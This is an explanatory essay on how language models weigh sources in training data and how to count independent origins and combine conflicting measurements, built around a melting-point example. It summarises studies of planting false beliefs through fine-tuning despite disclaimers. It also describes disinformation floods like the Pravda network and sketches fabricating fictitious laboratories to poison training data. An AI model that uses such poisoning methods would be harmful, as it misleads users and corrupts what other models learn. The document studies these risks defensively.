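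The preference appeared gradually and levelled off after about ten passes through the data. The position of the newspaper's name also mattered. When it came at the end of a biography, the model's internal states no longer grouped the newspapers by how well other texts supported them. A model that predicts each word from the words before it can't use a source named later, and many real documents put the reference after the claim or in a list at the end.

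These effects are real, but they mostly appeared when the evidence was evenly split. The outlets in the GPT-3 experiment disagreed one against one, and the styles in the Llama 2 experiment five against five. Krasheninnikov's group came closest to showing one trusted statement outweigh several texts that contradicted it, in a variation where the tags were right for 95% of the aliases. The model took up false definitions with the reliable tag more readily than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though five training questions about each alias contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

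### Separating true contexts from false ones

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to tell reliable text from unreliable text without a visible cue such as a tag or a style. They started from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After one false claim on a page, a good predictor should therefore treat the next claim as less likely to be true.

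Their toy data consisted of two facts in a row, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as a capital with its country. With probability ρ both attributes were the correct ones, and otherwise both were random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and use the result to predict the second. When the number of possible attributes is very large, this lowers its loss on the second attribute by

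−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 when half the examples are true, but only 0.056 when 99% are. Even so, a one-layer network trained on 99% true examples learned to do it. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples. After around 7,500 batches, a *linear separation* appeared rather suddenly, with a flat boundary through the space of the network's internal states dividing true contexts from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised attribute when the first pair was false. Small transformers trained on simple sentences about real people and places went through the same two phases.

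Larger models also respond to false contexts. When the researchers put two false sentences before a factual one, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Shifting the model's internal state towards the "true" side of the boundary tended to raise that probability again.

Evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, these labels record whether an event happened, so an article that correctly reports that a meeting never took place contributes a "false" event without making a false claim.

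In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training data. A network trained on the ten melting-point documents would memorise 152.0 first, because it is the most frequent figure. It could then treat 154.1 as a sign that a document is unreliable, and trust the next claim in that document less.

### Labels that training ignores

A document that openly describes itself as false should be the easiest kind to judge. Models mostly judge it correctly when it is in the prompt, but do much worse when fine-tuned on it, a failure researchers call *negation neglect*.

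In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that presented a false claim as fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in related tasks and often defended it under questioning, though the most blatant falsehoods held up less well. A disclaimer at the start of the documents did not prevent this. The apparent credibility of the documents' sources also made little difference, while consistency among the documents mattered more.

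Later experiments, in 2026, made the warnings much harder to miss. They used six invented claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document told its story as fact, between warnings, several sentences long, that the story was fabricated. Before training, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave answers that assumed the claims were true 2.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on the documents with warnings raised this to 88.6%, close to the 92.4% from the same documents without warnings. When the documents with warnings were put in the prompt instead, the figure was 15.3%. In a smaller model, labels such as "fiction" and statements that the claim had a 3% probability of being true failed in the same way. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) likewise describes models that still treat a document's core claims as real after fine-tuning on text explicitly marked as fictional,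 and proposes a separate module that edits the training updates.

A two-stage test with the smaller model suggests why this happens. In the first stage, the training data included denials of the false claim in answer to 150 questions. The resulting model denied the claim in conversation but predicted the labelled documents as well as a model that affirmed it (both had a loss of 1.12). In the second stage, training continued without those answers, and the model soon went back to affirming the claim.

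This is a problem for the case for leaving models to judge sources themselves, which relied on lower loss. To predict labelled documents, a model has to expect the label and the story that follows, but it doesn't have to apply the label when someone later asks about the story in a conversation. A model that applies the label and one that affirms the claim can fit the documents equally well, and for some reason training tends towards the second.

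The wording of a denial makes a large difference, though. When the denial was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the models affirmed the two claims tested in only 0% and 7% of answers. When a document warned that the claim was false and also named the real winner, the rate was intermediate, at 39.9%. In an informal follow-up, the forum user gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a bare statement that a document was false, but were significantly less likely to absorb the claim if the text named a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert's denial. Models may therefore respond best to signs of unreliability like those in their pretraining data. On this evidence, a sentence such as "the compound does not melt at 152.0 °C" should work better than a warning at the top of a page that still lists the figure.

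### When copying looks like reliability

A predictive model learns to favour features of sources that go with agreement, and copying easily produces agreement. Each of the eight handbook copies agrees with seven of the other nine documents, or 78%. Each modern paper agrees exactly with none of the other nine, or with one (11%) if values within 0.3 °C count as agreeing. With that tolerance, a data table would look seven times as reliable as a laboratory report on this question alone.

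Li's experiment shows that copies of one account can make a model trust a source more. The unattributed biographies that supported one group of newspapers all put a single invented set of facts into different templates. The model still learned to prefer the newspapers that agreed with them, and it kept that preference for people about whom there was no such support. The researchers also used this method on the model's preference for newspaper style. Equal support for novels and newspapers erased the preference, and a nine-to-one majority for novels reversed it.

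Whether the model trusts the modern papers therefore depends on the documents about other compounds. If most of those documents agree with modern measurements, the model learns to associate the features of a modern measurement with agreement, and may trust the modern papers here over eight copies. If most documents copy the 1931 handbook for every compound, the model learns to trust the data tables instead. The model can thus favor a reliable minority on one question if that kind of source usually agrees with the majority on others. This would help with an isolated error by otherwise poor sources. It would do little against a handbook that supplied a whole field with its figures, and could make matters worse if the handbook were mostly right, because the model would learn to trust it and accept its few errors too.

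A true value has consequences, an advantage that copying can't easily imitate. A manufacturer might instruct users to heat the compound to 155 °C before pouring, or a chemist might report that it was still solid at 153 °C. A model that connected these facts would have evidence against 152.0 from documents that never mention a melting point. But a coherent error can have consistent consequences too, and in Krestnikov's experiments with small models, the truth had no general advantage over errors that followed one rule. Discussing their own results, Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could mislead a model if they are prevalent enough to seem consistent.

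### From fine-tuning to full pretraining

Fine-tuning can teach a model to favour a source, even when only a random string identifies it. Krasheninnikov's group reproduced the effect, weakly, in a small network trained from scratch on lists of numbers, so it isn't limited to models that already know a lot about the world. In the pretrained models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. The preference for newspaper style in Li's tests also grew with model size.

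It is less clear that the same thing happens when a model reads trillions of words. The fine-tuning datasets were small and artificial, and the models went through them repeatedly. The tags usually predicted reliability perfectly, which no style of writing does. The effect also weakened with larger batches, where the model processes more texts before each update to its weights, and it practically vanished when one batch held almost all the data. Overall performance fell too, so the cause is uncertain, but the weakening is a reason for caution about pretraining runs with very different settings.

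Evidence from existing models is hard to interpret. They correctly describe Harry Potter as fictional, so negation neglect can't fully explain what models learn in pretraining. But they could have learned this from the many web pages that discuss the books as books, without learning to discount a story because of its label. Models' answers also favor institutional sources over social media when a prompt contains both, although repetition can reverse this. Even so, how a model treats sources in a prompt doesn't show how training on the same documents would have changed its weights.

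*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus through full pretraining, using saved versions of each. One test shows a model several obvious truths and falsehoods with labels, then asks it to label claims that are surprisingly true or are popular misconceptions. A model that goes by what sounds true does badly. Performance swung between good and bad during pretraining, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. On a different test, in which a tempting number pattern competed with simple arithmetic, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. If the ability to set aside a plausible falsehood is similarly unstable, a developer can't assume that the final version of a model will have it.

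These tests did not vary the reliability of sources in the pretraining data. Li's group said they did not run such an experiment because of the computing it would require. A convincing experiment would plant invented facts in the data before pretraining, with copies of an error outnumbering careful sources. It would then test the model on those facts with plain questions that name no source. It would also have to vary the number of copies separately from the number of independent origins, to find out whether the model distinguishes between the two.

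## Counting independent origins instead of documents

Going with the majority is often sensible, and a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet explains why. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two assumptions in modern form. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Voters are also right or wrong independently, so knowing that one voter is mistaken doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that probability approaches one as the group grows.

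If each of *n* independent voters is right with probability *p*, the probability that exactly *h* of them are right is *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ times the number of ways to pick *h* voters out of *n*. For eleven voters with 60% accuracy, adding up the cases from six to eleven gives the majority about a 75% chance of being right. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

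Those figures apply before anyone has seen the votes. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, distinguishes them from the probability that the majority is right given a particular split. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are *p*/(1 − *p*), raised to the power of its margin. Suppose the melting point had to be either "about 152" or "about 154", and each document had a 60% chance of being right. The eight-to-two majority has a margin of six, so the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. A reader who treated the ten documents as independent voters should then be 92% confident in the wrong answer.

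When there are more than two possible answers, voting can work even if each source is usually wrong. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava show that the most common answer is the best choice as long as the sources are independent and each is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. If there are ten equally likely false values, an accuracy of just over 9% is enough. When one of these assumptions fails, it is usually independence.

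### How correlation shrinks the count

Secret ballots do not make votes independent in the required sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence or learned the same method.

Taking the common cause as given does not rescue the theorem. Once we know what the 1931 handbook says, one copy tells us nothing more about the others, so the copies are independent in this narrower sense. But if the handbook is wrong, each faithful copy has no chance of being right, which violates the competence assumption. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

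For measurements, a simple formula gives the cost of dependence. Suppose *n* reports have the same standard uncertainty σ, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the reports were independent, the average of *m* of them would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of reports:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

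For a hundred reports with a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the effective number of independent reports is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. For a thousand, it is about 4.98, and adding more reports can't raise it above 1/ρ, which is 5.

In the melting-point example, the eight copies have a correlation of 1 with each other, and the modern measurements are uncorrelated with any other document. If all three origins were equally precise, a plain average of the ten documents would have a variance of (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²)σ², or 0.66σ². That average would carry as much information as 1.5 independent reports, while an equal average of the three origins would carry as much as three. Counting the copies separately gives one origin 80% of the weight, which wastes half the information in the set.

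The effective number also matters for votes. Jaksland uses a lower bound on the accuracy of a majority that Ladha proved in 1992. For voters of equal accuracy, it can be written as

(*p* − ½)² / ((*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)

If a hundred voters are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the majority is right at least 84% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, the guaranteed minimum drops to 73%, below the accuracy of a single voter, although the majority may do better than the minimum. Jaksland concludes that a majority view is still evidence when dependence is moderate and the individuals are fairly competent.

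A stricter limit applies when everyone in a group relies on the same evidence. Jaksland cites a result by Dietrich and List that, as such a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If a handbook is right 90% of the time, eight thousand people who rely only on it cannot do better than 90%.

### Goldman's followers, and a reply

In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such disciples give an outsider no more reason to believe the guru than the guru's word alone does.

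The proof compares how likely some testimony is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose an expert endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The expert's endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.3, or three. Now add a follower who repeats 80% of what the expert endorses, whether it is true or false. The probability that both endorse the claim is 0.72 if it is true and 0.24 if it is false, so the ratio is still three. Goldman calls such a follower a *non-discriminating reflector*, someone who may not repeat everything the expert says but is as likely to repeat the expert's errors as the expert's truths.

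A follower who repeated 80% of the true claims and only 40% of the false ones would double the ratio from three to six. Goldman says a follower can do this by reaching the belief through a separate route, such as another experiment, or by examining the expert's reasons critically enough to reject some bad ones. A compiler who copied 152.0 into a data table without checking the value did neither.

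Some philosophers think Goldman's argument dismisses too much. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman relies on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of experts on each side. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, reports Jennifer Lackey's 2013 reply that people who rely on someone else often use judgement in doing so. They may check the answer, or at least consider whether the source is reliable, and their agreement then adds some support of its own.

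Barnett accepts these cases but keeps the principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. Two students, Beth and Chad, sit a logic exam, and Beth is right five times in six. If Chad copies her blindly, their agreement leaves the probability that the answer is right at 83%. If he works independently and is equally accurate, it rises to 96%. If he copies her answer but has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting any mistake, their agreement makes the answer about 91% likely to be right. A partly dependent opinion therefore deserves some weight, but less than an equally accurate independent one. This supports Lackey's view of the cases, but also Goldman's test for judging them.

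In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the same fallible method, which they never misapply. They have not copied from each other, but their agreement counts only once because anyone could have predicted it. Two laboratories that prepare a sample in the same flawed way are in a similar position, so results with separate origins are not always fully independent. Barnett also describes a student who copies a neighbour's answer unless a die shows six, in which case the student writes the opposite. The student's answers differ from the neighbour's only because of the die, so the differences are not evidence about logic. Likewise, a copy of the handbook that misprints the value as "152.6" would look like a new measurement but contain no new evidence.

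### Following citations back

The first step in counting origins is to check whether each report's authors measured the value or took it from another document. If they took it, the next step is to find the document they cite and check it the same way, repeating until you reach a description of a measurement or can't trace the value any further. Reports that trace back to the same measurement form one group.

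Manoj and colleagues built software that collects optical properties of crystals from scientific papers and checks whether each value is the paper's own result. In its latest run, the software extracted 816 candidate values and flagged 86 as cited or comparison values. Without this check, it would have recorded each of the 86 as a new measurement, often under the wrong material. In 12 records, the software counted a single measurement twice because the paper listed it under two labels that are equivalent by the crystal's symmetry. The researchers recommend storing the number of independent sources with every value, so that training does not give a value from one paper the same weight as a value from twenty.

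Suppose three of the eight melting-point tables cite the 1931 handbook, four cite one of those three, and the last cites nothing. Tracing the citations puts the first seven in one group, but placing the eighth requires another method.

### What deduplication catches and misses

Developers already remove many duplicates from training data, usually to save computing and keep models from memorising passages. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. This catches identical files but misses copies that differ by a single character. A more tolerant method breaks each document into overlapping sequences of a few words and keeps only one of any two documents that share most of their sequences. This catches reposted articles with a new headline or a different advertisement.

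Neither method catches a reworded copy. One table might contain "The compound melts at 152.0 °C and dissolves readily in ethanol", and another "Readily soluble in ethanol; m.p. 152.0 °C". The entries give the same two facts, possibly from the same handbook, but share no three-word sequence.

Deduplication can also remove real evidence, because text filters measure similarity between documents, which is only a rough guide to whether they share an origin. Laboratories often describe routine measurements in standard phrases, so two reports might be identical except for "154.1" and "153.9". A filter could discard one as a near-duplicate even though it describes a separate experiment. Comparing documents by meaning instead of wording would catch more paraphrases, but it would make this mistake more often. The 1 °C rule for the patent data on melting points had the same drawback.

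### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

When a document does not name its source, its errors may reveal it. Similarly, the same bizarre wrong answer on two exam papers suggests copying far more strongly than the same correct answers do. Dong and colleagues turned this reasoning into a calculation. In their example, five sources state where five computer scientists work. The true values are in bold.

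| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **MIT** | **MSR** | **MSR** | **UCI** | **Google** |
| 2 | Berkeley | **MSR** | **MSR** | AT&T | **Google** |
| 3 | **MIT** | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |
| 4 | **MIT** | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |
| 5 | MS | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |

Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, with some changes. A simple vote therefore gets three of the five scientists wrong.

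Suppose an independent source gives a false value with probability ε, and the *n* possible false values are equally likely. Two independent sources both give the true value with probability (1 − ε)². They give the same false value with probability ε²/*n*, because both must err and their errors must match. If one source copies a proportion *c* of its values from the other, matching errors are far more common, since every copied error matches.

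With ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, a shared true value is 1.2 times as likely under copying as under independence, a shared false value is about 40 times as likely, and a disagreement between the two sources is one fifth as likely. The odds that one source copied from the other are the prior odds multiplied by the matching ratio for each item.

This can settle the case of the eighth melting-point table. Suppose someone compares it with the handbook on twenty other compounds and the two agree on 19. If all 19 shared values are correct, the odds of copying rise about sixfold. If two of them are false, the odds rise about 7,000-fold. The dates then show who copied from whom, which the formula can't determine.

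A shared mistake is strong evidence of copying only if independent sources would rarely make the same one. With two plausible false values instead of ten, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 40. Dong and colleagues extend their model to cover errors that are more common than others, such as outdated values. For measured quantities, exact agreement can suggest copying even when nobody knows the true value. If eight chemists had independently measured the melting point with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C, centred on 152.0, the chance that the other seven would all match the first chemist's 152.0 to the last digit would be about one in 50 million. If they had rounded to the nearest degree, the chance would be about 7%, and the agreement would be weak evidence of copying.

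This method is circular, because one must know which values are false to detect copying, and must allow for copying to work out which values are false. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two. In the example, their program initially put the probability of copying between sources 1 and 2 at 0.87, because they agree on three scientists. Once the program had provisionally chosen the true values, those two sources shared only true ones, and the probability fell to 0.18. The probabilities for sources 3, 4 and 5 stayed high. The program then had four of the five scientists right, and it got Carey right as well when it also estimated each source's accuracy. It has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise a heavily copied source wins the first vote, its errors are treated as true, and the program can't recognize the shared mistakes that would reveal the copying.

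A shared value is stronger evidence of copying the less likely it is to be true. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that this principle is of little help when sources copy from a good source. If sources are 99% accurate, each shared true value raises the odds of copying by less than 1%, so copies of an excellent handbook are hard to identify until one of its few errors turns up in them. Comparing every pair of sources is also difficult at scale, since a million websites form about 500 billion pairs. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) addresses this problem using the same principle.

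### Ten documents, three origins

The eight tables now form one group, and the two modern papers, which describe their own experiments, form two more. The count of eight to two becomes one to two. Under the earlier assumptions of two candidate answers and 60% accuracy, the probability of "about 154" rises from 8% to 60%. That confidence is modest, as it should be with three measurements. The calculation ignores their stated uncertainties, which matter when averaging them.

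A model that counts origins still needs to group similar values. Dong and colleagues give each copier a small vote because it may have obtained some values itself. If the probability of copying between each pair of tables is close to 1 and *c* is 0.8, the eight tables that give 152.0 get about 1.25 votes in total (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on). The two modern figures, 154.1 and 153.9, get one vote each, so 152.0 would still win as the most popular exact figure. If the modern figures count as the same answer, they win by 2 to 1.25. Dong and colleagues include an extension that lets similar values support each other in this way.

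If the values near −114 °C for ethanol's melting point come from several separate measurements, the rule still favors them over the supplier's single value of −130 °C. But if they all trace back to one measurement, the count is one to one and the rule gives no clear answer.

When no one can trace a report, a reader has to decide whether to assume it is independent of the others. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often draw on the same third party. Assuming a shared source seems safer for tables of physical constants, since their compilers seldom measure anything themselves.

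### Flooding the web on purpose

Most copying isn't meant to deceive, but anyone who knows that models tend to follow the most common answer can produce copies deliberately. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) gave malicious sources and unattributed copying as reasons not to believe a claim just because most sources make it.

About 150 websites known as the Pravda network republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that it had asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and that about a third of the answers repeated them. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only about 5% of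 answers repeated disinformation. They attributed the problem mainly to topics on which few reliable pages existed. Neither test separated what the models had learned in training from what they found by searching.

Counting origins is a good defence against this kind of flood, because republished articles lead back to a much smaller number of outlets. But a more careful attacker could invent the origins too. Ten fictitious laboratories could each report a slightly different melting point (151.8, 152.1, 152.3 and so on) in their own wording, with a plausible description of the method. If each wrote about only one compound, there would be no other mistakes to compare.

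One response is to count a report as a separate origin only if someone can establish who made the measurement and when. This makes it harder to produce many convincing false reports, because the attacker has to fabricate people and records that hold up when checked. It also excludes honest but poorly documented measurements, which are common among reported melting points.

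## Combining measurements that disagree

Grouping the ten documents by origin leaves three measurements of the melting point: 152.0 ± 0.5, 154.1 ± 0.2 and 153.9 ± 0.3 °C, where ± gives one standard uncertainty. Physicists have a routine for combining such results. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, traces it to 1929, when the physicist Raymond Birge began turning the best available measurements into one consistent set of recommended physical constants. The routine works well when laboratories state their uncertainties realistically, but metrologists still disagree about what to do when the stated uncertainties are evidently unrealistic.

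### Are the results comparable?

Someone has to check that the numbers describe the same quantity before averaging them, because an average of two different quantities doesn't describe either one. Two laboratories may have melted different crystal forms, as happened with 2-butylbiphenyl. Or one may report the temperature at which melting starts and the other the temperature at which the last crystal disappears.

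The check also covers known corrections. In *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed sixteen measurements of the gravitational constant *G*, which sets gravity's strength, and several of the values differ from those first published. One group's 1999 result rose from 6.6699 to 6.6723 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², as for every value of *G* below) after the group allowed for the air that its metal masses displaced and for their uneven density. The change was more than three times the uncertainty the group had first stated. Another team had accidentally applied a correction twice. A program that collected only the original papers would include both errors in its average.

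### The weighted mean

Suppose an average gives a share *w* to one measurement and 1 − *w* to another, and their errors are independent. The variance of the average is

*w*²*u*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*u*₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *w*/(1 − *w*) = *u*₂²/*u*₁². The most precise average therefore weights each result by one over the square of its standard uncertainty. For any number of results, the weighted mean and its uncertainty are

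x̄ = Σ(*x*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*u*ᵢ²)

*u*(x̄) = 1/√Σ(1/*u*ᵢ²)

For the three origins, the weights add up to 40.1, the mean is 153.84 °C, and its uncertainty is 1/√40.1, or 0.16 °C.

| Origin | Value (°C) | Weight (1/*u*²) | Share of the mean | Distance from mean, in units of *u* | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | 152.0 ± 0.5 | 4.0 | 10% | −3.67 | 13.47 |
| Document 9 | 154.1 ± 0.2 | 25.0 | 62% | +1.32 | 1.75 |
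| Document 10 | 153.9 ± 0.3 | 11.1 | 28% | +0.22 | 0.05 |

The true value, 154.0, is about one standard uncertainty from this mean. The agreement is this good because the 1931 chemist reported a fairly large uncertainty. If the handbook had given 152.0 ± 0.2, the weighted mean would be 153.20 ± 0.13, which is six standard uncertainties from the true value. The formula weights each result by the uncertainty its laboratory reported, so a wrong result does more damage when that uncertainty is too small.

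Another weakness of the formula for the uncertainty is that it contains the stated uncertainties but not the values. Three melting points that agreed to a hundredth of a degree and three that differed by fifty degrees would both give ± 0.16. *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data* (Trassinelli and Maxton, 2024) starts from this weakness.

### Testing whether the results agree

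The last column of the table supplies the missing check. Its sum is *chi-squared*:

χ² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)²/*u*ᵢ²

If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, each result typically lies about one standard uncertainty from the truth. Chi-squared then averages *n* − 1 for *n* results, because fitting the mean uses up one degree of freedom. For these three results it should be about 2, but it is 15.3. Chance alone would produce a value that large about once in 2,000 sets of three.

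The *Birge ratio* puts the same information on a more convenient scale:

*R* = √(χ²/(*n* − 1)) = √(15.27/2) = 2.76

A ratio near 1 means that the results scatter about as much as their uncertainties predict. With only three results, the ratio varies a lot by chance, and it exceeds 1.73 in one out of twenty sets of consistent results. A value of 2.76 is still too high to dismiss as chance.

The ratio doesn't show which result is faulty. The handbook contributes 13.5 of the 15.3, but only because the two more precise values happen to agree with each other and keep the mean near 154. According to Merkatas and colleagues, a high ratio means either that the experiments measured different things or that the stated uncertainties omit some source of error. The missing part is called *dark uncertainty* because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results.

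### Enlarging every uncertainty

Birge's remedy was to multiply every stated uncertainty by the same factor, usually *R*. The relative weights don't change, so the mean stays the same, but its uncertainty grows from 0.16 to 0.44 °C. The combined melting point becomes 153.84 ± 0.44 °C, and the true value is well within that range.

The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles the measured properties of subatomic particles, routinely enlarges its uncertainties this way. It calls the multiplier a scale factor and applies it only when the ratio is above 1, so that unusually good agreement doesn't make an average look more precise than its inputs justify.

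CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the physical constants, uses a different rule for *G*. It multiplies every uncertainty by an *expansion factor* just large enough that each result lies within two of its enlarged uncertainties of the mean. The factor therefore depends only on the worst-fitting result. For the melting point, this is the handbook value, which lies 3.67 of its original uncertainties from the mean, so the factor is 1.84 and the combined uncertainty is 0.29.

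One could instead choose the smallest factor that lets the results pass a chi-squared test at the 5% level, or the factor that makes the observed values most likely, which is √(χ²/*n*). The column for *G* gives the figures Merkatas and colleagues calculated from their sixteen results.

| How to choose the factor | Melting point | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest that passes a chi-squared test | 1.6 | 2.8 |
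| Maximum likelihood | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Birge ratio | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| All results within two enlarged uncertainties | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Merkatas and colleagues consider CODATA's rule too strict. Even if sixteen results are perfectly consistent, there is a 53% chance that at least one lies more than two standard uncertainties from the mean, and the rule would then enlarge uncertainties that were already correct. They prefer maximum likelihood, but its factor for *G* has a 95% interval from 2.2 to 4.6, so the choice among these rules matters less than it seems.

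With three results, the factor is hardly known. Trassinelli and Maxton describe a Bayesian version of Birge's method, which treats the factor as unknown and averages over its possible values. The enlargement is then √((*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3)) times the Birge ratio, which for sixteen results is 7% more than the ratio alone. For three results, the formula divides by zero, so the mean has no finite standard uncertainty without a further assumption about how badly laboratories misjudge their errors. The 0.44 is better read as a sign of the disagreement than as a precise figure.

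### Adding a spread between laboratories

Medical researchers who pool clinical trials usually add something to each uncertainty instead of multiplying it. Their *random-effects model* describes each result as

*x*ᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the true value and εᵢ is the random error that the laboratory allowed for. The new term, λᵢ, is an offset specific to that laboratory. The model assumes that the offsets follow a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation, τ, is the dark uncertainty.

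The most common way to estimate τ comes from DerSimonian and Laird. With *w*ᵢ = 1/*u*ᵢ², the average value of chi-squared under this model is

(*n* − 1) + τ²(Σ*w*ᵢ − Σ*w*ᵢ²/Σ*w*ᵢ)

Setting this equal to the observed chi-squared and solving for τ² gives, for the three melting points,

τ² = (15.27 − 2)/(40.11 − 19.06) = 0.63

so τ is 0.79 °C. (If chi-squared is below *n* − 1, the method sets τ to zero and returns the ordinary weighted mean.) Each result now gets a weight of 1/(*u*ᵢ² + τ²). The new mean is 153.44, with an uncertainty of 0.50.

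This is 0.4 °C lower than Birge's answer from the same data. Birge's method multiplies every uncertainty by 2.76, which leaves document 9 with more than six times the handbook's weight. Adding 0.63 to every variance makes the variances nearly equal, at 0.88, 0.67 and 0.72, because 0.63 is much larger than the differences between the original variances. The handbook's share of the weight rises from 10% to 28%, and the mean moves towards the handbook's value.

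Each method rests on an assumption that a chemist might question. Birge's method assumes that all three laboratories understated their errors by the same factor, although the two modern ones agree to within 0.2 °C. The random-effects model assumes that an offset is as likely to be upward as downward, which is doubtful for melting points because impurities nearly always lower them. The model treats the handbook's low value as one draw from a symmetrical distribution, and this lowers the combined estimate.

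### Averages that resist outliers

A third approach treats each stated uncertainty as a lower limit and lets the data suggest which laboratories fell short. Trassinelli and Maxton recommend a version first proposed by the physicist Devinderjit Sivia in 1996. The real uncertainty of each result can be any amount larger than the stated one, and each further doubling is equally probable. Averaging over these possibilities makes the likelihood of a result at distance *d* from the true value proportional to

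erf(*d*/(√2*u*))/*d*

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as *d* grows. For distant results, this likelihood falls only as 1/*d*, while a bell curve falls far faster. One stray value therefore can't drag the average far. Applied to the three origins, the method gives 153.99 ± 0.31.

One simulation with a true value of 1 included a single outlier that was far too high and was reported as three times as precise as the other results. The ordinary weighted mean was 1.166 ± 0.019. Birge's factor widened the uncertainty to ± 0.054, which still left the mean three standard uncertainties from the true value. The robust average was 1.018 ± 0.047. But in a simulation with no outliers and no hidden errors, the robust uncertainty was about twice the correct one. Each simulation used a single data set, so the results illustrate how the methods behave but don't measure how often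 each is right.

### Leaving a result out

Another option is to drop the handbook value. The two modern measurements alone give a mean of 154.04 ± 0.17, with a Birge ratio of 0.55. This mean is close to the true value, and its uncertainty is less than half of what Birge's method gives with the handbook value included.

Whether it is legitimate to leave out a result depends on the reason. Disagreement with the other results is a weak reason, because removing whatever disagrees is bound to make the rest look consistent. Mana, Massa and Predescu (2012), in *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data*, argue that comparing explicit hypotheses about the errors makes it unnecessary to discard results for disagreeing with the majority. A good reason applies regardless of the number the laboratory reported, such as an uncalibrated thermometer or an unpurified sample. A physical test can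 also give a good reason to leave out a result, as Bradley's freezer test did for 4-benzyltoluene.

In the handbook example, the documents may not contain such a reason to exclude the 1931 value. If the original paper describes the sample as "commercial grade", an analyst can exclude the value and say why. If nobody can find the paper, it is better to keep the value, use a method that allows for the disagreement, and report the answer with and without it. With Birge's method the two answers differ by 0.2 °C, and a reader who needs more precision than that should know that the result depends on a judgement about one old measurement.

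### What happens if the copies stay in

All these methods assume independent errors. An analyst who didn't trace where each value came from would enter 152.0 ± 0.5 eight times, and none of the methods would correct for the repetition.

| Method | Three origins (°C) | Ten documents (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 153.84 ± 0.16 | 153.08 ± 0.12 |
| Weighted mean, enlarged by the Birge ratio | 153.84 ± 0.44 | 153.08 ± 0.34 |
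| Random effects | 153.44 ± 0.50 | 152.45 ± 0.36 |
| Robust average | 153.99 ± 0.31 | 152.10 ± 0.32 |
| Repeatedly drop the worst result beyond 3*u* | 154.04 ± 0.17 | 152.00 ± 0.18 |

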